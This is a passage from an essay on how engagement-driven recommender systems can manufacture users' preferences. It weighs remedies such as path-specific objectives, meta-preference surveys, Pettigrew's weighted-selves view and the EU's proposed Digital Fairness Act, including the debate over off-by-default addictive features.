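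In the two-evening case, the software would score the second evening as if the first had not changed Ana's tastes. A second evening of outrage then counts for 0.3 instead of 0.9, so the outrage plan totals 0.6, less than cooking's 1.0. Her want was poor evidence of benefit because the software was rewarded for producing it, and this rule removes that reward. Without the reward, a taste the software produces is less likely to be one that merely happens to be profitable.

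But software that gets no credit for changing Ana also gets no penalty for it. Suppose the first evening of outrage had been worth 0.55 to her, slightly more than cooking. The software would show it to her for that 0.55, and she would acquire the taste as a side effect. This would happen even if the new taste were going to make her miserable, because the software ignores the effects of changing her tastes. It would also get no credit for introducing her to Handel. Carroll and colleagues warn that systems prevented from planning to manipulate people can still influence them in systematically undesirable ways.

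The company's staff could also bring the motive back by using long A/B tests to choose between two path-specific recommenders.

### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin think no analysis of causes can separate welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones, so a recommender has to learn what people think of their own preferences. They call these attitudes "meta-preferences", a term they use broadly enough to include second-order desires. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that only preserved his current tastes would preserve a dislike he wants to lose.

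People also care about how their preferences are changed, so Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict its effects on users should ask their permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it lists 1970s musicals among someone's interests, he could reply that he watched three of them with his mother and doesn't want more.

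This combines the endorsement test with Christman's question of whether the person would accept the process. It would help the version of Ana who resents her craving and has never had a way to say so. But permission is hard to give for changes that come in small steps. Few people would read forty requests, each about a 1% increase in viewing, and they would learn almost nothing from a single request to "personalise your experience". Someone who has never loved an opera may also struggle to judge whether she would like to become someone who does.

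Asking the person afterwards avoids that last problem. Under what Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, a system is acceptable only if the person, judging by her final preferences, wouldn't much rather have had some readily available alternative. They also want her short-term wants and long-term commitments to stay reasonably consistent. The company that turned Ana into a proud "night owl" would meet both conditions. She approves of her evenings, and her craving no longer conflicts with her idea of herself because the company changed that idea.

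Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might get around their proposal by changing people's meta-preferences, but they think these are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. That may be true of one lunch, but an app she uses every day for years might change that wish too.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a way to avoid giving the final self all the authority. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that a person whose values will change should judge her options by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Two evenings of outrage were worth 0.6 to Ana as she was at first and 1.8 to Ana as she became. With cooking, her tastes would never have changed, so both evenings together are worth 1.0 to her throughout. If her first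 self has weight *w*, outrage is worth

0.6*w* + 1.8(1 − *w*),

which is less than 1.0 only if *w* is more than two thirds. So the later Ana's approval counts without automatically deciding the matter.

However, a stronger manufactured taste has more influence on the average. If the company had made those evenings worth 3.0 to the later Ana, her first self would need a weight above five sixths for the average to favor her first self's preference. One could give the later Ana less weight because a company made her what she is, but that would be a historical test, and someone would have to decide which histories reduce a person's weight. Pettigrew's average shows how much depends on that decision, but it doesn't by itself identify which tastes are manufactured.

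Companies could still collect better evidence than they do by asking people about a taste both before and after they acquire it. If Ana says beforehand that she would like to enjoy Handel, and says a year later that she is glad she does, her two answers support each other. Her later contentment deserves more suspicion if she had said she would hate to become someone who watches strangers shout at waiters, and then became one.

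### Ranking by something other than engagement

A more modest change is to keep the ranking system but give it something better to predict. A platform can ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add that prediction to each post's score. In the earlier example, a friend's post scored 0.37 and an infuriating one scored 0.83, because predicted replies counted for so much. Suppose Ana has a 60% chance of calling the friend's post worthwhile and a 10% chance of calling the infuriating one worthwhile. If the prediction has a weight of 1, the totals are 0.97 and 0.93, and the friend's post ranks first. At a weight of 0.5, the infuriating post still ranks first.

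Choosing which question to ask people also means choosing a theory of what is good for them. "Did you enjoy this?" is close to hedonism or the attraction test, and "Are you glad you spent time on this?" is close to the endorsement test. With either question, the system learns from people's present attitudes, so if the feed has changed those attitudes, the system will serve the changed ones.

Published tests on live feeds provide much more evidence about the drawbacks of changing a feed than about manufactured wants. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than people who kept the usual ranking. Their political attitudes barely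 changed, and they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so removing engagement-based ranking doesn't automatically produce a better feed.

In a more recent test, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports that decreasing or increasing the number of hostile political posts people saw shifted their feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment shows that outsiders can rerank a real feed by what posts contain and affect people within days. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so they did not test ranking by what users themselves thought worthwhile.

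Neither team set out to measure whether people's tastes in posts had changed. Meta's year-long test of fewer notifications suggests that a company may lose little by serving people better. But a company will still be tempted to drop any survey signal that reduces viewing if viewing never recovers.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The European Union may take some of the choice away from companies. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state.

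Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid any business to design its website or app "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or in a way that otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. Similar wording in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal would also ban certain dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure people into choices) in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal counts ten of these in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), including fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add others without a new law.

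This ban mostly protects people from error and pressure. A fake notification gets Ana to open the app by making her think a friend has written to her, and desire theorists can already discount choices that rest on such mistakes. The ban's wording on distorting behaviour could cover more than this, because the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a consumer's decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). An interface could break the rule by keeping Ana watching, even if she never buys anything. But a regulator would need to know how she would have behaved without the distortion, which is the baseline problem again. If the app has already given her a settled taste for the videos, she may watch just as long with an honest interface.

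Article 17 avoids that problem by naming features. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI, and mainly requires that users can switch them off. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* notes that breaking such a rule would be unfair in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to show that the feature was likely to distort anyone's decision.

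An off switch works like the endorsement test. Ana can turn autoplay off if she resents its pull, or leave it on if she is glad of it. The switch doesn't help someone whose approval the company has produced. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that its measures could save consumers €13.7 billion a year, a figure that includes the value of lost time. Any such estimate depends on which hours count as lost, and an off switch lets each user decide that.

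The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before the proposal becomes law, and the rules would apply twelve months after entering into force. On 1 December Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, described this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal about children, as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Lawmakers will also have to settle how the two main articles fit together. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature could be illegally manipulative under Article 10 even if it has the off switch that Article 17 requires, and worries that companies will use the switch as a defence.

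### Off by default, or on with a switch

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but decided against it, partly because this would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Several members of the European Parliament want the stricter rule. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, who called the opt-out a "historic mistake". Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, objects that the opt-out leaves responsibility with users of apps whose design undermines their choices. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, says the aim is "more choice and control for consumers".

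In the European Commission's public consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. This figure doesn't measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and it excludes those who opposed any action. Apple, Google and TikTok were among the companies that told the Commission existing law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

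Defaults matter because many people never change them. Suppose 70 of 100 users would rather not have autoplay if they thought about it, and only one user in ten changes a setting. If autoplay starts on, 63 people are left with something they don't want. If it starts off, 27 go without something they do want. But if only 20 of the 100 would rather not have it, starting it on leaves 18 with something they don't want, while starting it off leaves 72 without something they do, so starting it on looks better. The Commission would need to know what users want on reflection, and it can't learn that from how many leave the feature on.

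Wrongly turning autoplay off by default is also easier for people to correct than wrongly turning it on. Someone who misses autoplay is reminded of it every time a video ends and can turn it on in seconds, while someone who would be better off without it gets no such reminder, because autoplay removes the moment at which she would have thought about stopping. This is a good argument for having it off by default. Companies would respond by urging everyone to switch it on, as they did with cookies, though the ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision should limit how often they could ask.

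There are serious reasons to let adults decide for themselves. A man who can't easily use his hands may depend on autoplay, and a woman who has thought about how she spends her evenings and likes them as they are doesn't obviously need an official's help. Officials know less than she does about what she enjoys. Even if they were right that her viewing did her no good, that wouldn't by itself give them the authority to stop her. These points count heavily against a ban, but much less against turning autoplay off by default, since an adult who wants it can still turn it on. Leaving the decision to adults also works only if they can act on it, and in the experiment on phone limits, most people used the limits only after surveys had walked them through the settings.

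A personal off switch also doesn't help much when the pressure comes from other people. If Ana turns off a Snapchat streak, her friend loses it too, so she may keep it on to spare him. If streaks started only when both friends asked for one, neither would have to disappoint the other by ending it.
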